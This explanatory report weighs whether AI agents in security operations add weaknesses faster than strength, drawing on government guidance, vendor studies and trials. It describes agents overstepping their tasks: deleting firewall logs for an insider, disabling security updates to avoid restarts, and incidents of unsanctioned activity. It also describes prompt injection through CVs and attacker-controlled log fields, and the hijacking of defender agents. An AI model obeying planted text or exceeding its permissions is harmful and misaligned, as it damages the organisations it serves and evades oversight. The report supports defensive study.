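# Do AI agents in cyber defence add weaknesses faster than they add strength?

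## AI agents in cyber defence and how they can add risk

Cyber defence means keeping intruders out of computer systems, detecting those who get in, and limiting the damage they do. Until recently, people did most of this work, with help from software that follows fixed rules. Security teams and governments are now giving some of it to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can plan and take actions as well as write text. It might search a company's records, lock a user's account or suggest a fix for a faulty program.

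*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, breaks an agent down into a model, external tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Each part makes the agent more useful but also widens the attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. Whether agents add weaknesses faster than they add strength is an empirical question, but it is awkward to answer because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products or models.

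### The work that agents are taking on

Most day-to-day defence happens in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes how the work is usually divided. Junior analysts sort incoming alerts, more experienced analysts investigate those that look real, and the most senior handle major incidents and search for intruders that no alert has revealed. The volume of alerts makes this work difficult. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, and other work in which up to 99% of alerts were false alarms.

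Incident response begins once an alert turns out to be real, and involves containing, investigating and recovering from the break-in. An agent can gather evidence, reconstruct what the intruder did and, if it has the access, shut the intruder out.

Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software that an attacker could use, so that the maker can fix them first. An agent doing this work reads code or tests a running program, reports suspected flaws and sometimes drafts the repair. Security teams do a related job, working out which known flaws affect their own machines. According to Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, an assessment that used to take an engineer a full day took agents under an hour in the company's internal tests.

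### One suspicious login

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at three in the morning from a country where the company has no staff, after failed attempts on dozens of other accounts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. It defines an incident much more narrowly, as something that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. The sign-in is an event, and the SOC has to find out whether it is part of an incident.

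Detection software compares the login with its rules and the clerk's usual habits, and raises an alert. The next step is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and urgent. A junior analyst would check whether the clerk is travelling, look at the device, and then close the alert or pass it on. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on Microsoft's product blog, describes an agent that performs this step for several kinds of alert, including those that follow mass password guessing. The agent labels each alert as a real threat or a false alarm and gives a step-by-step explanation.

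If the verdict is "real", someone has to find out how far the intruder got. Another Microsoft agent examines the account's risky sign-ins, summarises the risk and recommends a remedy. In the preview version that Microsoft documents, an administrator must approve the remedy before anything happens to the account.

The team then contains the intrusion by locking the account, ending its open sessions and disconnecting the clerk's laptop from the network. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software take some of these steps automatically, while staff can still choose others by hand. Afterwards the team removes whatever the intruder left behind, closes the way in and restores the affected systems.

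Speed matters most at containment, because an intruder who holds one account uses it to reach others. Microsoft (2026) describes a real intrusion in which the attacker had several high-privilege accounts by the second day and was starting to move through the network. The company's software acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of authentication attempts. Because this is a vendor's case study of its own product, it shows that such containment can work but is little evidence of how often it does. Microsoft introduced this kind of automatic containment in 2023 and later described it as a set of fixed, policy-bound controls. These act on known attack patterns before any language model starts to reason about the case, so this is not an example of an AI agent in use.

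### Agents that read and agents that act

Agents that only read and summarise can misjudge the payroll login, but they cannot lock the account. Others can change accounts, firewall rules or code, and their mistakes take effect at once. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent with broad write access that installs security patches on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, using its own permissions to delete logs that the insider had no right to delete and that an investigator would need as evidence.

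The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. A patching agent does not need to delete logs, and without that permission it cannot carry out an insider's request to delete them, however cleverly the insider words it.

Read-only access reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If an agent mistakes an intruder's payroll login for that of an employee on holiday, the intruder can continue undisturbed overnight. The agent also needs access to a lot of sensitive information to be useful, and ASD's ACSC points out that concentrating this information makes the agent an attractive target.

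What an agent may do is one setting; how closely a person supervises it is another. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after what Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes as several incidents of AI models carrying out unsanctioned or unintended activity. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports the three levels of human involvement in that advice:

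- Human in the loop: a person approves each action before it happens. The administrator reads the case against the payroll account and then locks it.
- Human on the loop: the agent locks the account itself, while an analyst watches and can intervene.
- Human out of the loop: the agent acts and nobody reviews it.

Mohsin and colleagues use a finer scale of five levels, from manual to fully autonomous, and argue that the level should vary with the task's complexity and risk. ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

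Human approval is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an analyst who has to approve hundreds of recommendations in a shift may well stop reading them. Monitoring an agent also requires a working off switch. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access and its link to the underlying model. The preview version of Microsoft's identity agent cannot be stopped or paused once a run has started, and a run covering 100 users can take 10 to 15 minutes. This is tolerable in an agent that only makes recommendations, but it would be a serious defect in one that could lock accounts.

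The NCSC also suggests that organisations may want to start with experiments during office hours, and extend autonomous work to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. This advice is sensible, but it delays autonomous work at night, when a company has the fewest people awake and the most to gain from automation.

### Prompt injection, and why security work is exposed to it

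Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI system reads so that the system treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in their CV telling it to approve them for interview, and the system may comply.

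The title refers to an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a command into a form and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model receives everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other material. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to prioritise their instructions or by labelling untrusted passages. David C thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever eliminate the problem as they did with databases.

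Agents in security work are unusually exposed to text written by attackers. A recruiter's system handles the occasional application from a dishonest candidate, whereas a SOC exists to study material that hostile people produced. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists log fields whose content an attacker can choose, including web addresses, email headers and the usernames entered in login attempts. Phishing emails and malware samples are entirely the attacker's work. In the payroll example, the intruder could have put words into the company's logs with a failed login, before gaining any access. How often such text sways an agent has to be measured. In the experiments of *Poisoning the Watchtower*, summarising was considerably more vulnerable than classifying alerts or recommending remedies, although organisations are likely to think of agents that only summarise as safe.

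David C prefers to treat the model as a "confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that an outsider can always talk into misusing its authority, and to limit that authority. One simple rule, which he takes from a discussion between two developers, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule works well for an assistant that handles email from strangers, but it is too restrictive to apply strictly in a SOC. An agent reading an intruder's log entries would be limited to the intruder's privileges, which should be none, so it could not lock an account. A defender who wants an agent to contain attacks has to break the rule to some degree. The obvious compromise is to put ordinary software between what the agent reads and what it does, and have that software enforce fixed limits, such as a cap on how many accounts the agent may disable in an hour.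 A fooled agent could still do harm within those limits.

### Three kinds of added risk

Agents can make a defender's position worse in three ways, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

An attacker may turn a defender's own agent against its owner, for example through prompt injection. They might also steal the credentials the agent uses to sign in to other systems, or compromise a tool it relies on, and the resulting activity looks legitimate in the logs because a trusted agent carried it out. An agent may also overstep its task without any attacker involved. ASD's ACSC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is meant to keep a system running and disables security updates because they require a restart. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attacker deliberately triggering automated containment so that the defence cuts off the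 organisation's own access. Fixed-rule automation seems open to the same attack, so the risk is not specific to agents.

Attackers may use tools and models built for defence. An agent that is good at penetration testing, which means attacking one's own or a client's systems with authorisation to find weaknesses, has most of the capabilities needed for an unauthorised attack. Similarly, attackers can exploit the software flaws that an agent finds if they have not yet been repaired. This would make attackers more numerous or more capable, though it would not create new openings in any particular defender's network.

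Defenders may also come to depend on a supplier that could fail, withdraw the product or lose a government's permission to offer it. If a SOC stops training junior analysts because an agent does the triage, it will be worse off when the agent stops than a SOC that never had one. Microsoft's identity agent, for example, requires a particular licence and a supply of the company's computing units, and Microsoft warns that it may change the preview product substantially before release. The NCSC places running a model on one's own hardware at the top of its scale of network restriction for other reasons, but doing so would also reduce this dependence.

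Of these risks, only the defender's own agent is an attack surface in the strict sense, because only it gives an attacker a new point of entry or influence. The broader term is "exploitable dependency", which means something a defender relies on whose capture, misuse or loss would help an attacker. The distinction matters because least privilege and human approval can shrink an attack surface, but they cannot stop a criminal from downloading a testing tool or help when a supplier stops providing its service.

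### What "faster" would have to mean

Agents add strength when they prevent harm that would otherwise have happened, and weakness when they cause harm that would not have happened without them. They add weakness faster than strength if the harm they cause rises by more from one year to the next than the harm they prevent. This can happen even while agents do more good than harm. Suppose agents prevent ten break-ins and cause one in the first year, then prevent twelve and cause four in the second, all equally severe. The number caused has risen by three and the number prevented by only two, but defenders are still eight break-ins better off than they would be without agents, down from nine. If the trend held, the advantage would disappear after another eight years.

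Measuring the weaknesses and strength that agents add requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe, in which attackers used agents and defenders did not. Vendors rely heavily on that comparison. Microsoft argues that a defence that waits for a human to begin will always be at a disadvantage. eSecurity Planet's opinion piece *Autonomous AI Defense* goes further, arguing that the only way to close the gap is to let AI detect and remedy attacks at machine speed. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, by contrast, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would hardly include locking accounts during an attack.

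Vendors are partly right about speed, but they tend to credit agents with gains that come from older automation. Microsoft says it disrupts attacks such as ransomware in three minutes on average, and attributes this to its fixed-rule layer, which a defender could keep without using agents. The fair comparison is therefore with a SOC that already has good conventional automation. Agents probably improve on that more in sorting alerts and investigating than in the first emergency lockout.

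A hospital that refuses to buy agents takes no tools away from attackers, so the risk that criminals will adopt defensive tools should not affect its decision. A government deciding what to fund, publish or restrict should consider that risk, because attackers would have fewer such tools to adopt if developers as a group released fewer.

Prevented break-ins are hard to count, so in practice one would measure proxies. Proxies for strength include the time from an intruder's first entry to containment, the share of real intrusions that a SOC catches, and the number of flaws for which users have installed a fix, since finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. The exposure from a defender's own agents is roughly the product of how often hostile text or plain error makes an agent act wrongly, how much damage its permissions allow, and how many such agents are in service. Exposure can rise even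 as agents go wrong less often, if organisations respond to better models by giving them wider access. For tools that attackers use, the useful measure is the share of attacks that would have failed or never started without them.

Dependence on suppliers is the hardest risk to express as a yearly rate. The loss of a major supplier may happen only once in a decade but affect thousands of organisations on the same day, so last year's incident count could be zero even if exposure had doubled. An organisation can measure its dependence better with a drill in which it switches the agent off for a day and sees how much of its defence still works.

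## What theory predicts about attackers and defenders

Most analysts who have compared the two sides expect AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, with a chance that the advantage later reverses. For *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, held a rapid consultation of experts. The experts expect attackers to gain in the near term because AI can more easily cut the steps and time needed to find flaws and deceive staff than those needed to check alerts, coordinate teams and install repairs. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) make the same forecast in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, after reviewing research and reported attacks.

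Withers (2025) is more guarded in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank CNAS. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but identifies three things that could reverse this: the rising cost of running the best models, attacks that need no human at any stage, and AI's persistent unreliability. Withers says the report gives more space to these dangers than to the defenders' case because a reversal would do so much damage, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

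The agreement about the near term is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three works reason mainly from the same structural differences between attack and defence. The National Academies' experts also acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI does either job. Guo and colleagues relied on tests of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best. The structural arguments don't depend on those results, so they are worth examining one at a time.

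### One success is enough

A defender has to protect every machine and account all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Agents strengthen this old argument because they let attackers make many attempts with little effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting in, and one who makes 300 has a 95% chance. An attack that fails against one organisation may still work against another. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers care most about scale and defenders about reliability, and that AI readily provides scale but not reliability.

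However, getting in is only the start of most intrusions. The intruder still has to gain privileges, move through the network and reach something valuable, and during this phase the defender needs only one success. If an intruder has five steps left and the security team has a 20% chance of noticing each, only about a third of such intrusions will finish unnoticed.

Withers points out that human attackers usually steer an intrusion through a communication link, which defenders can look for. An agent that could adapt to a network without outside instructions would not need this link. In September 2025, Withers still regarded a fully autonomous hacker as speculative.

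A more recent bulletin from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, covers software that lets AI agents carry out stages of a break-in (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 1 December 2026). CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such software at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Attackers who used it worked faster, reached more organisations and tried more varied routes, but their techniques and the flaws they targeted were familiar. This fits the prediction about scale, but it doesn't show that a larger share of attempts succeeds. It also suggests that ordinary defences still work where organisations have them.

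### Cheap mistakes and cheap checks

An attacker whose tool fails can usually adjust it and try again. Guo and colleagues contrast this with AI intrusion detection, where a false alarm interrupts legitimate work and a missed intrusion may undo the whole defence. Defenders also have to verify a machine-written repair before it goes onto a live system.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made this the central point of a September 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. Martin (2026) reports the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Defenders act on the systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can take down remote access for the whole staff, and a bad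 firewall rule can stop part of the business. Some board members would see little difference between such disruption and an attack. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

Attackers also find out quickly whether they have succeeded, because the break-in works or the malware contacts its operator. Defenders often get no such signal. A quiet night may mean that the agent kept intruders out, that nobody tried, or that someone got in unnoticed. This difference affects both how people can use models and how fast the models improve. Withers explains that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own actions succeed, works best where a computer can check the result.

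These are good arguments, but they apply to particular tasks more than to attackers or defenders as a whole. Searching one's own code for flaws is defensive work that is easy to check, since an agent can often confirm a suspected flaw by making the program crash. Attackers also face some tasks that are hard to check. Withers notes that a computer cannot easily tell whether a step in an intrusion has brought the attacker closer to the goal. If ease of checking is what matters, agents should help defenders most in vulnerability research and least in live response to an attack.

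Mistakes also hurt some attackers more than others. A ransomware gang working through thousands of companies loses little when one attempt fails, but a spy who has spent months inside a ministry could lose all that work through one mistake. Attackers who don't mind being discovered or harming bystanders probably gain the most from unreliable tools. Withers gives the example of NotPetya, malware that Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion of damage.

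Chismon does not rule out automated defence. The post offers five criteria for judging the risk of automating an action: its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one payroll clerk's account is low-risk by most of these criteria, because it affects one person and an administrator can undo it in minutes, whereas changing the firewall rules for a whole hospital is high-risk. Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. A mistake in such uses does little immediate damage, but mistakes may still be common. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found that models were easiest to manipulate when summarising.

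The predicted surge had not arrived when Chismon wrote. Martin reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the previous months, with no comparable rise in attacks. CISA's bulletin ten weeks later makes that less reassuring, though it describes the attacks CISA found and doesn't establish how much the total has risen.

### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders can know their own systems far better than an outsider does, and the National Academies' experts base much of their long-term optimism on this. They imagine replacing periodic security reviews with a continuous process in which AI finds and repairs flaws, detects intruders and responds, using one up-to-date picture of the organisation's systems. This works better the more an organisation can see of its own infrastructure, and attackers would find it hard to copy. A large bank might manage it, but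 a town council with forgotten servers and incomplete records has much less of an advantage.

Defenders can also search code for flaws before attackers do. A software maker can examine a program before releasing it, and an AI developer can give defenders early access to a powerful model. Withers suggests a phased release, in which maintainers of the most critical software use a new tool first and fix the flaws they find before anyone else can use it.

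Cost may limit this advantage. The best results increasingly come from running a model for longer. Withers worries that defenders could not afford to do that across everything they own, while an attacker could afford to study one promising part. The price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers still charge a lot for their newest models. The worry seems most serious for software an organisation wrote for itself. When millions of organisations run the same program, they can share the cost of one thorough search, and Withers counts such pooling among the defenders' strengths.

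Finally, defenders can redesign the systems that attackers target. They can rewrite a program in a language that prevents memory errors, or divide it so that a break-in to one part gives no access to the rest. These measures block whole classes of attack, including attacks through flaws that nobody has found. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents joint work with the NCSC and lists hardening systems among the ways AI could help defenders.

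The most ambitious version is formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. People have done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but Guo and colleagues note that it took tens of person-years and that changing verified software means redoing proofs. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require. Owners would still have to replace old systems, which takes years and which many put off.

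### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Agents increase capacities that both sides already had, such as how many flaws they can find per month. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. One of their measures of the balance is D divided by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means attacking is easier.

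Suppose an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence. The measure, defensive spending divided by the attack spending needed to overcome it, is one third. If the defender doubles its spending and the attacker now needs $8 million, the measure falls to a quarter, so the growth in spending has favoured defence. If the attacker needs only $4 million, it rises to a half, and the growth has favoured attack. There is therefore no single "cyber balance" that holds at every level of spending.

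Garfinkel and Dafoe's models suggest that growth in investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. Their simplest illustration is a border wall. A wall along half the border achieves little because invaders go round it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value. An article in War on the Rocks applies the idea to software. When both sides start finding more flaws, the attacker gains at first by finding some that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds every flaw.

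A hypothetical calculation shows the pattern and what it depends on. In this example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender independently find the same share of them. The middle column counts the flaws that the attacker can use if the defender repairs everything it finds. The last column counts the flaws that the attacker can use if users install only half of those repairs.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if users install every repair | Usable flaws if users install half |
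|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If users repair flaws promptly, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls as both find more. It never falls if half the repairs are missing, because as both sides search better, the attacker finds more of the flaws that users have left open. Whether defenders gain the advantage in the long run therefore depends at least as much on repairing flaws as on finding them. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix, which suggests that the last column may be closer to reality for many organisations.

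The middle column may be too optimistic in other ways. Nine usable flaws are plenty for an attacker who needs one. Withers describes modern software as so dense with flaws that finding them all is impractical, and developers keep adding new code. However, the calculation assumes that the two sides search independently, and they may well use similar models that find similar flaws, which would help a defender who searches first. Guo and colleagues raise the possibility that randomness in AI's output will instead lead attackers to flaws that defenders miss, even when defenders search harder. Withers treats it as an open question whether a stronger model finds everything that a weaker one does. If it does, a defender with the better model has little to fear from attackers with worse ones.

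### The capability/vulnerability paradox

A defender who benefits from agents may come to depend on them. Schneider (2016), in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, calls a military version of this problem the capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes a force more effective, but the force then relies on networks that an enemy can attack.

Schneider's main example is the radar that guides an anti-aircraft missile. The manufacturer of one digital upgrade advertised that it raised the chance of a kill from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. The upgraded radar is also easier to operate and can receive target data from elsewhere. But its network, software and outsourced hardware give an enemy something to attack, while the old radar's isolation generally protected it. Crews who train only on the new equipment may also lose the skill to recognise a deception and override it.

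The important distinction is between a digitally enabled force, which can carry on when the technology fails, and a digitally dependent one, which can't. A SOC that uses an agent for triage is enabled if it keeps analysts who can investigate the payroll login themselves, and dependent if it has let them go. Withers adds that people who work with automation tend to trust it too much, lose expertise and lose track of what the system is doing, and then have to take over when it fails. To avoid this, the SOC has to pay people to practise work that the agent normally does, which uses up some of the savings that justified buying the agent.

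Schneider's larger concern is war. A weaker state has a reason to strike a dependent opponent's networks early in a crisis, and the stronger state has a reason to strike first. This reasoning applies poorly to a company facing criminals, who attack all the time. The paradox also doesn't independently support the view that attackers have the upper hand, because Schneider assumes it. In later work, Schneider ties the danger to the combination of how far a state depends on a capability and how well its adversaries can exploit the weaknesses that come with it. For cyber defence, this usefully corrects the word "paradox", since a defender can gain from agents while working to reduce both its dependence on them and adversaries' ability to exploit their weaknesses.

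### Precedents from before AI agents

Security software caused security problems long before language models did. Antivirus programs have to open files that may be malicious, and they usually run with high privileges. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, found flaws in Symantec's antivirus products that let an attacker take over a computer by sending an email, even if nobody opened it. An AI agent that reads logs is exposed in a similar way, because an attacker can plant instructions in them. Symantec could fix its flaws by changing its code, but no one has a complete fix for this kind of attack, which is called prompt injection.

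The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, came through a trusted supplier. Intruders whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring networks. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update, but the intruders followed up on only a small fraction of them. Customers who followed security advice by updating promptly installed the back door. Defenders regained some advantage by finding and eventually redirecting the intruders' communications, which Withers describes as central to learning how far the breach had spread.

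In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its own security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, with no attacker involved. Withers argues that attackers are taking less time to work out from a published patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs, so defenders feel pressure to install patches automatically and at once. The outage showed what can happen when a flawed update reaches everyone together.

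Organisations kept using security software after these failures, and they were probably right to. The cases show how bad a failure can be but provide little evidence of how often to expect one. In all three, the danger came from software with high privileges on many machines. An agent with the same privileges and as many customers would carry the same risk, and it could also be attacked through prompt injection.

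### A break-even example

A hypothetical organisation faces 200 attempted break-ins a year. Each has a 1% chance of causing a $0.5 million loss, so the organisation expects to lose 200 × 1% × $0.5 million, or $1 million a year. An AI agent would cut this loss by 30%, saving $0.3 million a year. It would also attract 20 hijacking attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success. Whether the agent reduces losses overall depends on how much damage it could do if hijacked.

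| | Read-only agent | Agent with write access |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | $0.3m | $0.3m |
| Cost of one hijacking | $1m | $3m |
| Expected loss added (20 × 1% × cost) | $0.2m | $0.6m |
| Net result | $0.1m better off | $0.3m worse off |

The organisation should adopt the read-only agent and reject the one with write access. An agent is worth adopting only if a hijacking would cost less than $1.5 million. The agent with write access would break even if better controls halved the chance of a hijacking to 0.5%, or if it prevented 60% of ordinary losses instead of 30%. The second possibility deserves some weight, because write access is meant to stop intruders sooner, but the table gives both agents the same benefit. The calculation also leaves out the agent's price, and a licence costing $100,000 a year would cancel the read-only agent's entire gain.

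Vendors often cite rising attacks as the reason agents are necessary, but the rise justifies giving an agent write access only if attacks on agents grow more slowly than other attacks. If ordinary attempts double to 400, the saving doubles to $0.6 million and the agent with write access breaks even. If attempts on the agent double as well, the added loss reaches $1.2 million and the organisation is worse off than before.

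Treating the number of attempts on each route as fixed is a more serious simplification, because attackers choose the weakest route. Suppose the agent achieves its 30% saving by cutting the success rate of ordinary attempts to 0.7%. Each ordinary attempt then costs the organisation $3,500 on average, while each attempt on the read-only agent costs $10,000. If attackers' gains roughly follow the victim's losses, they have good reason to switch to the agent. Every attempt that switches adds $6,500 to the expected loss, so 16 of the original 200 are enough to wipe out the $0.1 million gain. Some attackers will instead move to a neighbouring company that has no agent, in which case the organisation still benefits, but part of its saving becomes a loss for the neighbour.

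The calculation also treats each organisation in isolation. If 1,000 organisations use the same read-only agent, they should expect 200 hijackings a year between them, at a total cost of $200 million. If the hijackings are independent, there will be between 170 and 230 in almost every year. If they all come from one shared flaw that attackers exploit everywhere at once, a typical five-year period might have four years with no hijackings and one with 1,000, costing $1 billion. The yearly average is the same in both cases, so the difference doesn't show up in any single buyer's calculation.

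The difference still matters because recovery depends on resources that run short when everyone needs them at once, such as specialist investigators and replacement equipment. A hijacking that costs $1 million in an ordinary year could cost much more during such a shortage. If shortages pushed the average cost of a hijacking above $1.5 million, even the read-only agent would cost more than it saves.

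## Trials and surveys of agents in detection and incident response

The break-even example assumed that an agent prevents 30% of an organisation's losses from break-ins. Researchers have mostly measured how quickly and accurately analysts and agents deal with alerts, which is easier to observe than prevented losses. Agents clearly help with that work, although the largest published gain depends on letting the agent close cases that no person sees.

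### Analysts with and without an agent

The most informative trial is Microsoft's test of its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts labelled each email malicious or harmless, and earned more for speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with suspected attacks first. The other 59 saw the emails in that same order without knowing that an agent had chosen it.

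Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. In normal use, the agent closes any report it judges harmless, so analysts have fewer emails to read. Bono therefore calculated the figure by combining the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The shorter queue accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the other 17%.

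The headline figure also depends on the agent making no mistakes. The agent happened to classify all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono planted false verdicts to see how analysts would handle them. Microsoft's internal measurements suggest the agent normally catches about 80% of malicious emails and about 80% of its warnings are right. With that accuracy, the gain falls to about fivefold. It falls to about threefold if 20% of reported emails are malicious instead of 12%, because there is less harmless mail to skip.

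A fivefold gain is still impressive for a tedious job, but it may reduce protection. Unaided analysts caught 79% of malicious emails. Analysts working with the 80% agent caught 70%, because they also dismissed some of its correct warnings. Bono found no statistically significant difference after adjusting for experience, and concluded that the extra speed doesn't reduce protection. But with only about 50 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest drop.

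The most worrying result came from the planted errors in which the agent cleared a malicious email. Analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the difference was small, and analysts who saw the verdict misjudged the email 54% of the time, against 48% in the control group. Bono treats the missed attacks as a reason not to show people the emails that the agent has cleared, since they will probably agree with it. The missed attacks are also a reason to doubt human review as a safeguard, because an attacker who tricks the agent into clearing an email, through prompt injection for example, makes the analyst more likely to clear it too.

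Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) describes a randomised trial of longer investigations, run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to stored files and one about failed logins. Those who used an agent from Dropzone AI were 45% faster than the manual group on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. Their accuracy was 97% on the first and 85% on the second, compared with 86% and 81% for the manual group. The completeness of their work fell by 16% from the first alert to the second, compared with 29% for the manual group.

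The alliance claims a 22–29% improvement in accuracy in its press release, *New CSA study finds AI improves analyst accuracy* (2025). That figure must be based on a different measure, because the scores above work out to relative improvements of 13% and 5%. Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member, though IT Brief New Zealand reports an assurance that the company did not influence the findings. Two cases are too few to show how the agent performs against an unusual attack.

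Evidence from working SOCs is weaker, though it supports the same conclusion. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar organisations that had not. Security Copilot is an assistant that summarises incidents and suggests responses. By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents 30% faster relative to the others. The gain was not statistically significant in the first two months, and only barely so in the third. Bono, Grana and Xu acknowledge that adopters may also have hired staff or bought other software at the same time. Their main analysis excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably removes most serious break-ins.

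Laboratory trials of the same assistant had similar results. One on security incidents found that it cut the time taken by 23%, and *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) found that administrators using it were about 30% faster and 35% more accurate. Microsoft ran or took part in all of these studies.

Academic teams have worked more closely with individual SOCs. Mohsin and colleagues' prototype cut the share of false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one, though analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks it had imposed by mistake. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent more than a year inside a SOC building an AI companion for its analysts. The more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more they trusted its output and the more productive they became.

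Most organisations will not get that kind of tailoring. According to *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from Sophos, a large security company, most assistants in use keep nothing from one session to the next. They lose the information that yesterday's identical alert was harmless, or that blocking a certain range of addresses last month cut off remote access for staff.

### Agents investigating on their own

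Benchmarks score an agent working without an analyst on cases with known answers. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an incident-response agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real threats and dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. According to the paper, experienced analysts typically recognise 85–90% of threats and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, but those ranges come from general SOC data, not from people working on the same cases.

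Real threats made up 60% of the cases in that test, but in a SOC nearly every alert is false. If 1% of the 4,484 alerts that an average team receives in a day were real, and the agent were as accurate as in the test, it would pass on about 44 of the 45 real ones, along with some 1,180 false alarms. The queue would shrink by almost three quarters, which would greatly ease the staff's workload. But 96% of the remaining alerts would still be false, so it would be reckless to let the agent lock an account whenever it judged an alert to be real.

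Older methods do most of the sorting before any data reaches a language model. Sophos reports that in one fortnight its systems used simple matching, correlation rules and purpose-built machine-learning models to reduce 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 serious alerts, fewer than 50 per organisation. Sophos thinks reasoning models should be used after this filtering, to gather evidence about the remaining alerts. This supports the view that agents should be compared with a SOC that has good conventional automation.

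Agents do worse when they aren't told where to look. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which tests how well agents follow a chain of evidence through 57 tables of security logs, the best model scored 0.606. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the most capable models available "fail badly" when they have to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. The same survey describes much better results on a narrower job. A system that turned written threat reports into detection rules for cloud services achieved 92% precision and 98% recall, meaning most of its rules were right and it missed few.

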